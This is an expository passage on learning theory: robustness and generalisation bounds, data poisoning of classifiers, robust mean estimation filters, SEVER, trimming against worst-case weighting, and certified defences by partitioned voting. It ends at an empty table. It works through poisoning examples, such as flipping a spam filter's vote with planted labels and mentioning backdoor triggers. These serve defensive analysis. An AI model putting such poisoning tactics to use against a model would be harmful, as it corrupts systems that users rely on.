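A learning algorithm generalises if the gap between its expected loss and its training loss tends to zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. It is weakly robust if there are collections D_n of possible test sets, each of n examples, with two properties: a fresh test set belongs to D_n with probability tending to 1, and the largest difference between the average loss on any test set in D_n and the training loss tends to zero. Xu and Mannor proved that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust.

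Robustness implies generalisation because the expected loss is the average over all fresh test sets. The test sets in D_n have nearly the same loss as the training set, and the others are too rare to change the average much when no loss exceeds M. Conversely, if the algorithm generalises, its expected loss is close to its training loss. By the law of large numbers, the average loss on a large test set is usually close to the expected loss, and so to the training loss. We take D_n to be the collection of test sets whose average loss is close to the training loss.

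The equivalence explains little, because that last step defines D_n by the outcome the theorem is about. Xu and Mannor suggest thinking of the members of D_n as perturbed copies of the training set, but the definition doesn't require them to resemble it, and it no longer uses cells or distances. The definition is close to a restatement of generalisation, and it gives no independent way to check whether an algorithm has the property.

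Algorithmic robustness has independent content, but it isn't necessary for generalisation. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier generalises by the law of large numbers. Yet if that classifier is right about a training example and wrong about another example in the same cell, ε(s) is 1.

The theorem has the advantage of applying to one distribution at a time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had shown in 2009 that a form of stability characterises which problems are learnable, but their definition of learnability requires a single rate of convergence for all distributions. This rules out many algorithms that work well on the data they are used on. Xu and Mannor offered weak robustness as a first attempt at a characterisation without that requirement.

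### Later bounds with fewer cells and milder averages

The factor √K is not an artefact of a careless proof. In 2020 Qian and colleagues established a lower bound for multinomial counts that also grows as √K, so no inequality covering every distribution can do better. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, avoided this obstacle by letting the bound depend on the training sample. They count the number T of cells that contain at least one training example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

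ε(s) + ζ·((√2 + 1)·sqrt(T ln(2K/δ)/n) + 2T ln(2K/δ)/n),

where ζ is the largest loss of the trained model, rather than of any model the algorithm might have returned. K now appears only inside a logarithm.

The main difficulty was to bound the total probability of the empty cells without adding up an error for each one. All the training examples lie in the occupied cells. If those cells together have a true probability of at least 1 − c, the empty cells together have a probability of at most c, however many there are.

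Suppose the 100,000 training examples occupy only 100 of the 10 billion cells in the ten-dimensional example. With ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the new term is about 0.45, compared with 372 for the old one. But the new bound is worse when the examples occupy all the cells. In the three-dimensional example with 1,000 occupied cells, the new term is 1.0 and the old one is 0.12. The new bound is therefore useful when the data are concentrated in a small part of the space. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved that if the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, decrease exponentially or faster, T grows no faster than the logarithm of n, up to constants.

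Kawaguchi and colleagues ran experiments on standard sets of small pictures, such as handwritten digits. With cells of diameter 0.1, T was tiny compared with K on every dataset. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because K is about 10^784 for pictures of 784 pixels, so T would be tiny beside K even if every picture had its own cell. The bound is small only if T is small compared with n, the number of training pictures. In another experiment they reduced each picture to three numbers by random projection, which left fewer than 30 of 100 cells occupied for about 60,000 pictures. They judge their bound significantly tighter there too. But with losses up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give a term of 0.16 for 30 occupied cells, which is larger than the old counting term of 0.05 for 100 cells. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute their bound before seeing the training data.

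None of this changes ε(s). *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (Than, Phan and Vu, 2024) shows that this term can make the bound useless. Under the loss that counts 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε(s) equals 1 if even one cell contains both a correctly classified training example and a possible error. Where classes overlap, so that identical inputs sometimes have different labels, this happens even to the Bayes classifier, the best possible classifier. Neither a different finite division into cells nor more data prevents it.

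They replace the single worst cell with an average over cells. One version replaces ε(s) with the largest loss difference in each cell, weighted by the cell's share of the training data. Another uses the typical difference within each cell instead of the largest, and a third uses the average loss in each cell directly. None of these versions requires the algorithm to be robust.

Than and colleagues compared the bounds on 20 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, using 10,000 cells. The bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues ranged from 1.34 to 1.53, and a bound above 1 is useless. Using the largest difference in each cell gave practically the same values. Using typical differences lowered the bound to between 0.55 and 0.92, and using average losses lowered it to between 0.44 and 0.63. For the most accurate network, which misclassifies 16%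 of new pictures, the best bound was 44%.

Those figures relied on 50,000 held-out pictures to estimate the losses within cells. Anyone with that many pictures can measure the classifier's error directly, to within about 0.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The bounds are more useful for explaining where errors arise than for replacing a test set.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, removed the need to estimate anything within cells. Their bound is the training error plus an amount that depends only on the number of cells, the number of training examples in each and the chosen confidence level. They computed it for 30 ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million parameters, using 200 cells and 95% confidence, and every result was below 100%. For one large network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error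 of 20.3%, the bound was 30.0% when they placed the cells using held-out pictures and 40.1% when they placed them at random.

The added amount does not depend on the model, so it is 36.7 percentage points for every network when the cells are placed randomly. The bound therefore ranks networks by their training error alone. Another network in the comparison has a higher training error (10.0%) and a lower test error (14.3%), but its bound of 46.6% is worse than the 40.1% bound of the less accurate network. Than and Phan also note that the bound becomes informative only above roughly ten thousand examples. Even so, it gives a real guarantee for large networks without modifying them, which the original theorem could not do. It still assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be judged.

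### Why a robust algorithm can be easy to poison

All these theorems assume that training examples are sampled at random, which excludes a poisoner. Their bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ allows for an unlucky sample but not for examples chosen by an attacker. The definition of robustness doesn't cover poisoning either, because it compares two examples under one trained model, and poisoning changes the model.

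Majority voting shows how much these differ. It divides the possible inputs into regions and gives each new input the label that most training examples in its region have. Xu and Mannor list it as their first example of a robust algorithm. If each combination of region and label is one cell, all examples in a cell have the same label and receive the same prediction. They therefore have the same loss, so ε(s) = 0 for every possible training set, which is the most robust an algorithm can be by this definition.

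Suppose one region contains nine training messages, five labelled spam and four labelled legitimate. Most are spam, so the filter blocks every new message in the region. If an attacker changes one label from spam to legitimate, the vote becomes 4 to 5 and the filter lets all of those messages through. The change leaves ε(s) at zero. The training error also stays the same, because the filter's output differs from four of the nine labels in both cases.

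Stability compares two models, one trained with a given example and one trained without it. Uniform stability requires that removing any one training example changes the loss on any example by at most β, which shrinks quickly as the number of training examples, n, grows. Xu and Mannor show that the Lasso is not stable, using a construction from earlier work by Xu and colleagues.

The construction gives the Lasso two copies of every feature, which agree on all training examples but one. In that example, the true value and the first copies are all 0, but the second copies are not. If the example is in the training set, the Lasso can put its weight on the first copies and predict the 0 exactly. If it is left out, the two sets of copies are interchangeable, so the Lasso may use the second set, and its prediction for the missing example can then be very wrong. Repeating the remaining examples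 keeps the copies interchangeable, so a larger training set does not remove the problem. The Lasso is still robust, because robustness requires only that its loss change gradually from one input to the next.

Stability gives some protection against poisoning because it limits how much each replaced example can change the loss, and these limits add up. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite a bound by Bousquet and Elisseeff for least-squares regression with a squared penalty. If the single input lies between 0 and 1 and the target between 0 and B, then β, the limit on how much removing one example can change the loss on any input, is at most 2B²/(cn), where c is the penalty coefficient and n is the number of training examples. With B = 1, c = 0.1 and n = 100,000, that is 0.0002. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most about 0.0004. An attacker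 who replaces 100 examples can therefore change the loss on any input, including a targeted one, by at most 0.04, provided the planted values stay within the same ranges. At a contamination rate of 1%, or 1,000 examples, the limit rises to 0.4, which is a much weaker guarantee.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, include the attacker in the stability analysis. They study training across many machines, called workers. A central server combines the workers' updates and discards those that fit badly with the rest. Some workers may have poisoned data but otherwise follow the training procedure. Others may be Byzantine, meaning they can send the server anything. The paper examines how much the model can change when one honest example changes while f of the N workers misbehave.

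For convex losses, Boudou and colleagues proved that poisoned data worsen stability by an amount proportional to f/(N − f). Byzantine workers can worsen it by an amount proportional to sqrt(f/(N − 2f)) once they make up at least a third of the total. With 40 bad workers out of 100 (f = 40, N = 100), these expressions are about 0.67 and 1.41, before constant factors. Poisoners do less damage because they must fix their data before training starts, and the loss function limits the updates those data can produce. A Byzantine worker can watch the honest updates and respond to a tiny change in them with an enormous change in its own. A stability of β implies an expected generalisation gap of at most β on the honest workers' data, so this guarantee depends explicitly on the number of attackers, whereas Xu and Mannor's does not.

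### Training and test distributions that differ

At the end of their paper Xu and Mannor sketch an extension to data from the wrong distribution. Let the training examples come from μ_s and the test examples from μ_t. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected test loss is at most

training loss + ε + M·sqrt((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n) + Σ |μ_t(C_i) − μ_s(C_i)|.

The proof adds one step to the earlier one. The observed shares N_i/n are close to the cell probabilities under μ_s, and replacing those with the probabilities under μ_t adds at most M times the sum of their differences to the bound. The final sum should therefore be multiplied by M, but the printed formula omits this factor. The omission doesn't matter for losses between 0 and 1.

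The sum depends only on the total probability of each cell, so it is zero if the test data differ from the training data only by small movements within cells. Mansour and Schain developed the idea in 2014 for domain adaptation, the problem of training on one kind of data and predicting on another. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), they encode prior knowledge about how far apart the two distributions may be, and their bound differs from the original mainly in its first term, the training loss.

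The formula also applies when a fraction η of the training data is corrupted. In Huber's model, the training distribution is (1 − η)μ_t + ηN, where μ_t is the test distribution and N is the attacker's distribution. The training and test probabilities of cell i then differ by η·|μ_t(C_i) − N(C_i)|. Because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, these differences sum to at most 2η, so contamination adds at most 2ηM to the bound.

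The same limit holds against a stronger adversary who inspects the sample and then replaces a fraction η of it. Replacing one example takes 1/n from one cell's observed share and adds 1/n to another's, so ηn replacements change the shares by at most 2η in total. The definition of robustness covers every training set, including poisoned ones, so the rest of the proof still works with ε(s) for the poisoned set. With M = 1 and η = 0.01, the earlier figure of 0.12 becomes 0.14.

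Since losses are never negative, the saving mentioned in the proof halves the added term, reducing it to ηM. The region with nine messages reaches this limit exactly. If honest mail there is five-ninths spam, changing one of the nine labels leaves the training error at 4/9 but raises the true error to 5/9, a gap of 1/9.

The formula limits the gap between the clean expected loss and the loss on the poisoned training set. It does not limit the loss on the poisoned set, which may itself be high. Limiting that loss requires an algorithm that finds the model with the smallest training loss. Replacing a fraction η of the data raises the average training loss of any fixed model, including the best one, by at most ηM. An algorithm that finds the minimum therefore returns a model at most about 2ηM worse than the best one, apart from ε(s) and the counting term.

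With M = 1 and η = 0.01, the allowed increase is two percentage points, which would be good protection. But finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is intractable in general, and practical algorithms minimise the hinge loss or the squared error instead. Those losses can be large, and with M = 100 the same η allows an increase of 2.

The limit also applies only to the average loss. Suppose a majority-vote filter has 100,000 training messages, and only three of them, all legitimate, are in the region where a rival's bid will fall. An attacker adds four messages labelled spam to that region. The contamination rate is 0.004%, so the formula allows the average loss to rise by at most 0.00008, but the filter still blocks the bid and every message like it. A backdoor can also stay within the limit if honest mail almost never contains its trigger.

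## Theorems on a corrupted fraction of the data

When an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the data, a learner that could find the model with the fewest training errors would lose only about 2η in accuracy, and no learner can do much better. Kearns and Li proved this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* for malicious noise, a setting that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each time the learner requests an example, the adversary supplies it with probability η. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm, and may send anything.

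### Two worlds that look the same

Kearns and Li let the learner request spam and legitimate mail separately and require its error on each class to be below e. Suppose only four messages exist, u, v, w and x. In world A, u and v are spam while w and x are legitimate. In world B, v and w are spam while u and x are legitimate. The two worlds differ only in the labels of u and w, each of which makes up a fraction e of its class.

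In world A, the adversary uses its turns to send w labelled as spam and u labelled as legitimate. The spam that the learner receives then contains u in proportion (1 − η)e and w in proportion η, and the rest is v. In world B the adversary does the reverse, so u and w swap proportions. The two streams are identical when η = (1 − η)e, which gives

η = e/(1 + e).

For e = 5% this is 4.8%. In both worlds, 4.8% of the spam is then u and 4.8% is w, and the legitimate mail is likewise the same in both. More data can't help, and any verdict on u is wrong in one of the worlds, where it misclassifies 5% of a class. A higher η doesn't help the learner either, because the adversary can choose not to corrupt some examples.

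This limit holds even with unlimited computing time. It is also close to the best possible, since Kearns and Li showed that, for a finite set of rules, choosing the rule that disagrees least with a large sample works whenever η is below e/4. For an error of 5%, the highest tolerable rate therefore lies between 1.25% and 4.8%.

Random mistakes are much easier to handle. If each label flips independently with the same probability, efficient algorithms for many kinds of rule can reach any accuracy at any noise rate below one half. The malicious adversary does more damage because it can concentrate on rare messages. A learner that sees only spam tolerates even less corruption. Kearns and Li proved that when the rule requires several yes-or-no features at once, chosen from n, this learner tolerates a corruption rate of less than e/(n − 1). With 101 features and e = 5%, the rate must be below 0.05%.

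Malicious noise corrupts examples at random, so the adversary can't decide which good examples to destroy. Under "nasty" noise, the adversary sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the adversary's ability to choose makes essentially no difference to a learner with unlimited computing time, or to an efficient learner that has to cope with every distribution of inputs. It can make a large difference when the learner has to handle only one known distribution. For any ratio r, there are rules that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

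That result assumes, as cryptographers generally believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The gap arises because a clever algorithm can learn from messages that appear with both labels, since the malicious adversary must have supplied at least one of the copies. For algorithms that ignore such contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. Blanc and colleagues built the rules in their example from cryptographic functions, so the large gap may not arise for ordinary classifiers.

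### Mean and median

Estimating an average is the simplest learning problem, and it shows how much the choice of method matters. If an attacker takes data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and moves a random 1% of the points to 1,000, the mean shifts by about 10. Moving them to a million instead shifts it by about 10,000. The median shifts by about 0.013 in both cases, to the point with 50.5% of the clean data below it. An attacker who moves only points from the lower half can shift it by about 0.025. An attacker can move the median arbitrarily far only when η, the corrupted fraction, reaches one half.

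If an attacker can only add points and η = 1%, no method can guarantee an error below about 0.013. Two bell curves whose means are 0.025 apart overlap so much that the attacker can add points to each and make the two mixtures identical. Any estimate from this mixture must be at least about 0.013 away from one of the means. More data can't remove this minimum error, which is roughly proportional to η.

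The floor also depends on what the statistician knows about the clean data. If they know only that its standard deviation is at most σ, 1% of the clean values might lie 10σ from the rest, since these would add only 0.01 × (10σ)² = σ² to the variance. An attacker can therefore plant or delete such a group and shift the mean by 0.1σ without being detected. Diakonikolas and Kane show that, for a corrupted fraction η, the floor is of order η for a bell curve, η·sqrt(log(1/η)) for distributions with tails as thin as a bell curve's, and σ·sqrt(η) when only the variance is bounded. With η = 1% and σ = 1, these are about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. Without any assumption about the clean data, the error has no limit. For example, if 1% of insurance claims account for most of the cost, an attacker who deletes them removes most of the average.

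### Many dimensions

Learning algorithms usually represent an example as a list of numbers, so the mean is also a list. A simple robust method is to take the median of each coordinate separately. Each median is off by at most about 0.013, but an attacker can shift all of them at once, and the errors combine by Pythagoras's theorem. In 10,000 dimensions, the total error can reach 0.013 × sqrt(10,000), or about 1.3. In general, it grows as η·sqrt(d), where d is the number of dimensions, while the lower bound on the error stays at order η. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, grows at the same rate.

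John Tukey's median, from 1975, does reach an error of order η. It is a point that is central along every direction, not just along the coordinate axes, but computing it is intractable in general. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the methods then available could tolerate many outliers in theory but seemed unusable on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

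Inspecting points one at a time doesn't solve the problem. In 10,000 dimensions, a clean point typically lies about sqrt(10,000) = 100 from the mean, so a planted point at distance 100 looks ordinary. If 1% of the points lie at that distance in the same direction, they move the mean by 1. If they lie in random directions, their effects mostly cancel, so an algorithm only needs to detect outliers that shift the mean in the same direction.

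### The filter

Outliers that pull together also stretch the data. If a fraction η of the points shifts the mean by an amount s along some direction, those points must lie about s/η away on average, which adds at least about

η · (s/η)² = s²/η

to the variance along that direction. In the example, a shift of 1 with η = 1% adds 100 to a variance that should be 1. The direction of largest variance is easy to compute, even in thousands of dimensions. The filter, which Diakonikolas, Kane and four co-authors introduced in 2016, uses this as follows:

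1. Compute the mean of the current points and find the direction v along which they vary most.
2. If the variance along v is close to what clean data would have, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along v, and find a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than clean data would put there.
4. Remove the points beyond the cutoff and go back to step 1.

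Among 100,000 clean points from a normal distribution, about 6 lie more than four standard deviations from the mean along a given direction. If 1,000 points do, nearly all of them are corrupt, and removing all 1,000 discards only about 6 clean points. The proof shows that whenever the variance is too large, there is a cutoff beyond which at least two thirds of the points are corrupt, so each round of removal leaves a cleaner set.

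The stopping rule guarantees the accuracy. If no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the error in the mean is at most of order s₀ + sqrt(ηλ), where s₀ is how far deleting a fraction η of the clean data can move their mean. With λ = 0.05 and η = 1%, the second term is about 0.02. Some planted points may remain in the set, but their effect on the mean is too small to matter.

Cutoffs of this kind require thin tails. When only the variance is bounded, the filter instead randomly removes some of the points farthest along v, each with probability proportional to its squared distance. It always removes the farthest point, so the procedure must end. On average it removes at least as many corrupt points as clean ones, and with probability at least two thirds it never removes too many clean ones.

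The guarantees are as follows, leaving out constants and, in the sample sizes, logarithmic factors:

| Clean data | Quantity estimated | Error | Examples needed | With η = 1% and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails as thin as a bell curve's, known covariance | Mean | η·sqrt(log(1/η)) | d/η² | Error 0.02 from 100 million examples |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | Mean | σ·sqrt(η) | d/η | Error 0.1σ from 1 million examples |
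| Bell curve, unknown covariance | Covariance | η·log(1/η), relative | d²/η² | Error 0.05 from 1 trillion examples |

The proofs assume that deleting any fraction η of the clean data leaves the mean and variance almost unchanged in every direction. A small genuine subgroup far from the rest can violate this assumption. The filter can't distinguish such a subgroup from planted points, and in a test on European genetic data it discarded data from some real people in poorly sampled countries. The smaller error in the first row also requires knowing the covariance, because a variance of 1.05 is noticeable only if you know it should be 1.

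The constants in the original analysis were very conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation often removed no outliers, so they tuned the cutoff until it discarded roughly a fraction η of the points. Each round takes time proportional to the size of the dataset. In the worst case the filter needs about d rounds, because an attacker can spread the outliers over many perpendicular directions. Later versions handle many directions at once and need far fewer rounds.

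### What efficient algorithms give up

For a bell curve, the filter's error is larger than the floor by a factor of sqrt(log(1/η)). This is about 2 for η = 1% and 4 for η = one in a million, so the loss is modest. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) explain this factor in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*. Even in clean data, the most extreme fraction η of the points lies about sqrt(log(1/η)) standard deviations out, so the filter can't remove planted points at that distance without also removing too many clean ones.

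A filter can avoid this problem by looking along several directions together. If the variance is slightly too large in many perpendicular directions, a filter that combines them can use a stricter cutoff, because a clean point is very unlikely to be far out along all of them at once. If only a few directions are suspicious, an exhaustive search of the small space they span is feasible. An algorithm from 2018 reached an error of order η this way, but its running time grew with the square of the dimension. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, reduced the running time to almost proportional to the size of the data.

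These faster and more accurate methods work in Huber's model, where the attacker only adds points. If the attacker can also delete points, there is evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid the extra factor. The evidence is a proof about statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to compute averages of bounded functions, up to some tolerance. Most known methods, including the filter, belong to this class. Any such algorithm that achieves error below η·sqrt(log(1/η)) needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows faster than any power of the dimension. An algorithm outside the class might still do better.

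If the clean data have bounded fourth moments (averages of the fourth power of the distance from the mean), the smallest achievable error is of order η^(3/4), or 0.03 for η = 1%, but the filter guarantees only an error of order η^(1/2), or 0.1. To do better by similar means, an algorithm would have to check that a set of points has bounded fourth moments in every direction. Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li showed that this check is intractable if the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about graphs, is true. Diakonikolas and Kane note that this rules out only the most natural way of extending the existing techniques.

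A third gap appears when only k of the mean's d coordinates are nonzero. In principle, the number of examples needed is proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor in d, but known efficient algorithms need k², which is a hundred times as many when k = 100. The algorithm in the 2024 paper reaches the lowest possible error, of order η, with about k² examples, and the statistical query results suggest that efficient algorithms cannot improve on k².

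### From averages to trained models

Most training algorithms repeatedly average gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss changes when the model's weights change. The algorithm moves the weights against the average gradient until that average is close to zero. A single corrupt example can have a gradient large enough to move the weights anywhere. Replacing each average with a robust estimate of the mean gradient prevents this, but it requires running the filter at every step.

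SEVER, a 2018 method by Diakonikolas, Kane and others, is much faster. It trains a model in the usual way until the average gradient is near zero, then computes each example's gradient at that model and applies the filter to these gradients. It retrains on the remaining examples and repeats these steps until the filter removes nothing. At that point the gradients have no suspicious direction, so their average is close to the average over clean data, and the model is nearly a stationary point for the clean data too.

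A small regression example shows why SEVER filters examples by their gradients rather than their losses. Suppose 99 clean examples have input 1 and target 1, and one planted example has input 100 and target 0. Least squares through the origin gives a slope of 1 on the clean data but about 0.01 on all 100 examples, because the planted input is so large. At that slope, each clean example has a squared error of 0.98 and the planted one has 0.96, so a defender who removes the example with the highest loss would remove a clean one. But the gradients sum to zero at the least-squares solution, so the planted example's gradient has magnitude 196, as large as the other 99 combined. Removing the planted example restores the slope to 1.

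SEVER's guarantee assumes that clean gradients have bounded variance in every direction at every model the algorithm might consider. Under that assumption, SEVER finds a model whose average gradient on clean data is of order sqrt(η). In linear regression, if the noise has variance 1 and the inputs have bounded fourth moments and vary in every direction, the learned weights are then within order sqrt(η) of the true ones. The guarantee is much weaker for a neural network, because a small average gradient doesn't imply a small loss. Like the earlier limits on average loss, it gives little protection against targeted poisoning.

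Under stronger assumptions, regression can also match the lower bound on error. If the inputs and the noise are both Gaussian and the attacker only adds points, the 2023 algorithm estimates the weights to within order ση, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. It selects examples by their target values. The mean input of the clean examples it selects points along the true weights, so the weights can be recovered from a robust estimate of that mean. No earlier polynomial-time algorithm had achieved this error.

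Stronger guarantees are possible when the attacker is restricted. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers corruption that affects only the noise in the targets and cannot depend on the inputs. The error can then fall to zero as the data grow, even when η is close to 1. Such corruption is a reasonable model of a faulty instrument, but not of someone who chooses which examples to falsify.

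### A corrupted majority

When more than half of the data may be corrupt, no algorithm can return a single reliable answer. Suppose only a fraction α = 1% of the data is clean. An attacker can generate 99 other clusters with the same size and shape but different means, and there is no way to identify the real one from the data alone. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm therefore returns a short list of about 1/α answers, at least one of which must be close to the truth. A few trusted examples could then be enough to identify that answer.

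The filter has to change because it removes points far from the centre, and the centre is now unknown. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a multi-filter that can split the data. It again finds a direction of large variance. If almost all the points lie in one interval along that direction, it removes the distant ones as before. Otherwise it divides the points into two overlapping sets, one on each side. The overlap is wide enough that, wherever the true mean lies, one of the sets keeps nearly all the clean points. The multi-filter then processes each set separately.

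Repeated splitting could produce an enormous number of sets. To prevent this, the algorithm splits a set only if the squares of the two new sizes add up to no more than the square of the old one. For example, it can split a set into two that each contain 60% of its points, since 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is less than 1, but not into two that each contain 80%.

The error is necessarily larger than before. For a bell curve, the smallest achievable error is of order sqrt(log(1/α)), about 2 standard deviations when α = 1%, while the basic multi-filter guarantees an error of roughly 1/sqrt(α), or 10 standard deviations. Versions that use higher moments come closer to the minimum, but their running time increases quickly with the order of the moments.

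### Trimming against worst-case weighting

Robust statistics gives less weight to examples with high loss, while robust optimisation gives them more. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 99 examples and 50 on the hundredth. The ordinary average is about 0.6. A trimmed average that drops the highest 1% is 0.1, so training on it ignores the hundredth example. The average over the worst tenth is (9 × 0.1 + 50)/10 = 5.09, and almost all of it comes from the hundredth example.

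The worst-tenth average is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. The adversary reweights examples instead of moving them, and can give no example more than ten times its usual weight. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that such methods trade the average loss against a measure of how widely the losses spread. An outlier affects the spread far more than the average. In this example, it raises the average by 0.5 and the standard deviation from 0 to about 5.

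Whether to use trimming or worst-case training depends on what the last example is. Worst-case training would distort the model to fit a typing error, but trimming would let the model predict poorly for a patient with a rare disease. The losses are the same in both cases, so choosing between the methods requires information from outside the data.

Several papers try to combine the two approaches by trimming the highest losses and then training on the worst of what remains. Suppose 89 losses are 0.1, ten are 2, and one is 50. The worst ten average 6.8, of which the outlier contributes 5. If the method first drops the highest loss, the worst ten of the rest average 2, so training concentrates on the difficult group. *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression* (2026) studies a criterion of this kind, which averages only the losses between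 two chosen percentiles. It proves a robustness result for regression with this criterion and examines the effect of the choice of percentiles.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies the idea to models that predict how long patients survive. The learner first chooses weights q′ that favour examples with small losses, with a limit on how much data it may discard. An adversary then picks the worst weights q from a set around q′. When that set contains only q′, the method reduces to trimming. The losses in many survival models aren't sums over patients, so the paper derives a gradient method for them. For losses that are sums, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms with error guarantees and is, by its own account, the first formal study of the combined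 problem.

The combination works if outliers have higher losses than genuine difficult cases. An attacker can avoid the trimming by planting examples with losses just below the cutoff, and the second stage then gives them up to ten times their normal weight. In the regression example above, the planted point had a lower loss than any clean point, so trimming by loss would have kept it.

### When nobody knows η

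The filter uses η to set its cutoffs, but in practice nobody knows what fraction of a dataset is corrupt. Lepski's method runs a robust estimator with a series of guesses for η, from large to small, and keeps the smallest guess whose estimate agrees with those from all the larger guesses, to within their error bounds. In most settings, the resulting estimate is almost as accurate as it would be if η were known.

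It is much harder to state how accurate the estimate is. Suppose a statistician has a million data points that look exactly like a standard normal sample, and knows only that η is at most 5%. The true mean might be 0, or it might be 0.01, with planted points hiding the difference. Planted points can hide it wherever the bell curve centred at 0.01, scaled to 95% of its height, fits underneath the curve centred at 0. The ratio of the unscaled first curve to the second is about exp(0.01x) at the point x, and it exceeds 1/0.95 only beyond x = 5, where a sample of a million rarely has any points. A valid confidence interval, one that contains the true mean with a stated probability, must therefore include both values, although the ordinary standard error is only 0.001.

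More data help very slowly, because the range that a normal sample covers grows only as sqrt(log n). *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proved that the best possible length is of order

1/sqrt(log n) + 1/sqrt(log(1/η)),

compared with 1/sqrt(n) + η when η is known. To halve the first term, the statistician has to raise the sample size to its fourth power, from a million to 10^24. The cost arises even if the data are perfectly clean, because the interval has to allow for corruption that might have been there.

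Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended the result to d dimensions, where n/d replaces n. They also found a computational obstacle that doesn't exist for the estimate. Any statistical query algorithm that achieves a diameter of order 1/sqrt(m) needs either exponentially many queries or precision that takes about d^m examples to obtain, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Halving the diameter therefore multiplies that exponent by four. They also give an algorithm that matches this limit.

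The loss from not knowing η depends on the kind of data. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) works it out exactly for yes-or-no data. The paper also considers a random network with some corrupt nodes. The link probability can be estimated as accurately as in the yes-or-no problem, but no confidence interval can adapt to an unknown η at all.

Even a weaker adversary can increase the amount of data needed for a short confidence interval. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) studies an adversary that can shift the true value behind some measurements, while every measurement still receives the same bell-shaped noise. If the size of the noise is also unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8), so halving its length takes at least 256 times as much data. If η were known to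 be zero, four times as much would be enough.

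## Certificates for single predictions

Guarantees that hold when a fraction of the data is corrupted limit only the average loss, so an attacker may still be able to choose which messages a spam filter misfiles. A contractor who has just emailed a bid wants to know whether an attacker could make the filter misfile that particular message.

A certificate covers one prediction. It consists of a number r and a proof that no change to r or fewer training examples would alter the prediction. The proof also holds when the training set is already poisoned: if the attacker made at most r changes, the clean data would have given the same answer. The defender therefore needs neither a clean copy of the data nor an estimate of η, only a judgement about whether anyone could have planted more than r examples. (Steinhardt and colleagues also called their defences certified, but they bounded the average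 loss.)

A certified prediction can still be wrong. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calls a prediction "certified stable" if no allowed change to the data can alter it, and "certified correct" if it is also right. The usual measure of a method is its certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that it gets right and certifies against a given number of changes.

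### Voting among models trained on separate parts

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained certificates for neural networks by limiting how many models any one example can influence. Their method has three steps:

1. Apply a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a whole number, and use that number to assign the example to one of k parts. For pictures, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
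2. Train one model on each part, without access to the others.
3. Give a new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself, because if it depended on the example's position in the list, one insertion at the top could move every later example to a different part. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

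Take 101 models that vote 70 to 31 that a message is legitimate. An inserted training example goes into one part, so it can change at most one vote. Nineteen insertions can at worst make the vote 51 to 50, which leaves the answer unchanged. Twenty might make it 50 to 51, but only if each one reaches a different model on the winning side and changes its vote. The true breaking point may therefore be well above 20. In general,

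r = (v₁ − v₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The vote of 70 to 31 therefore withstands 19 insertions but only nine alterations.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. The certified count in the table is the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

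| Data and attack | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
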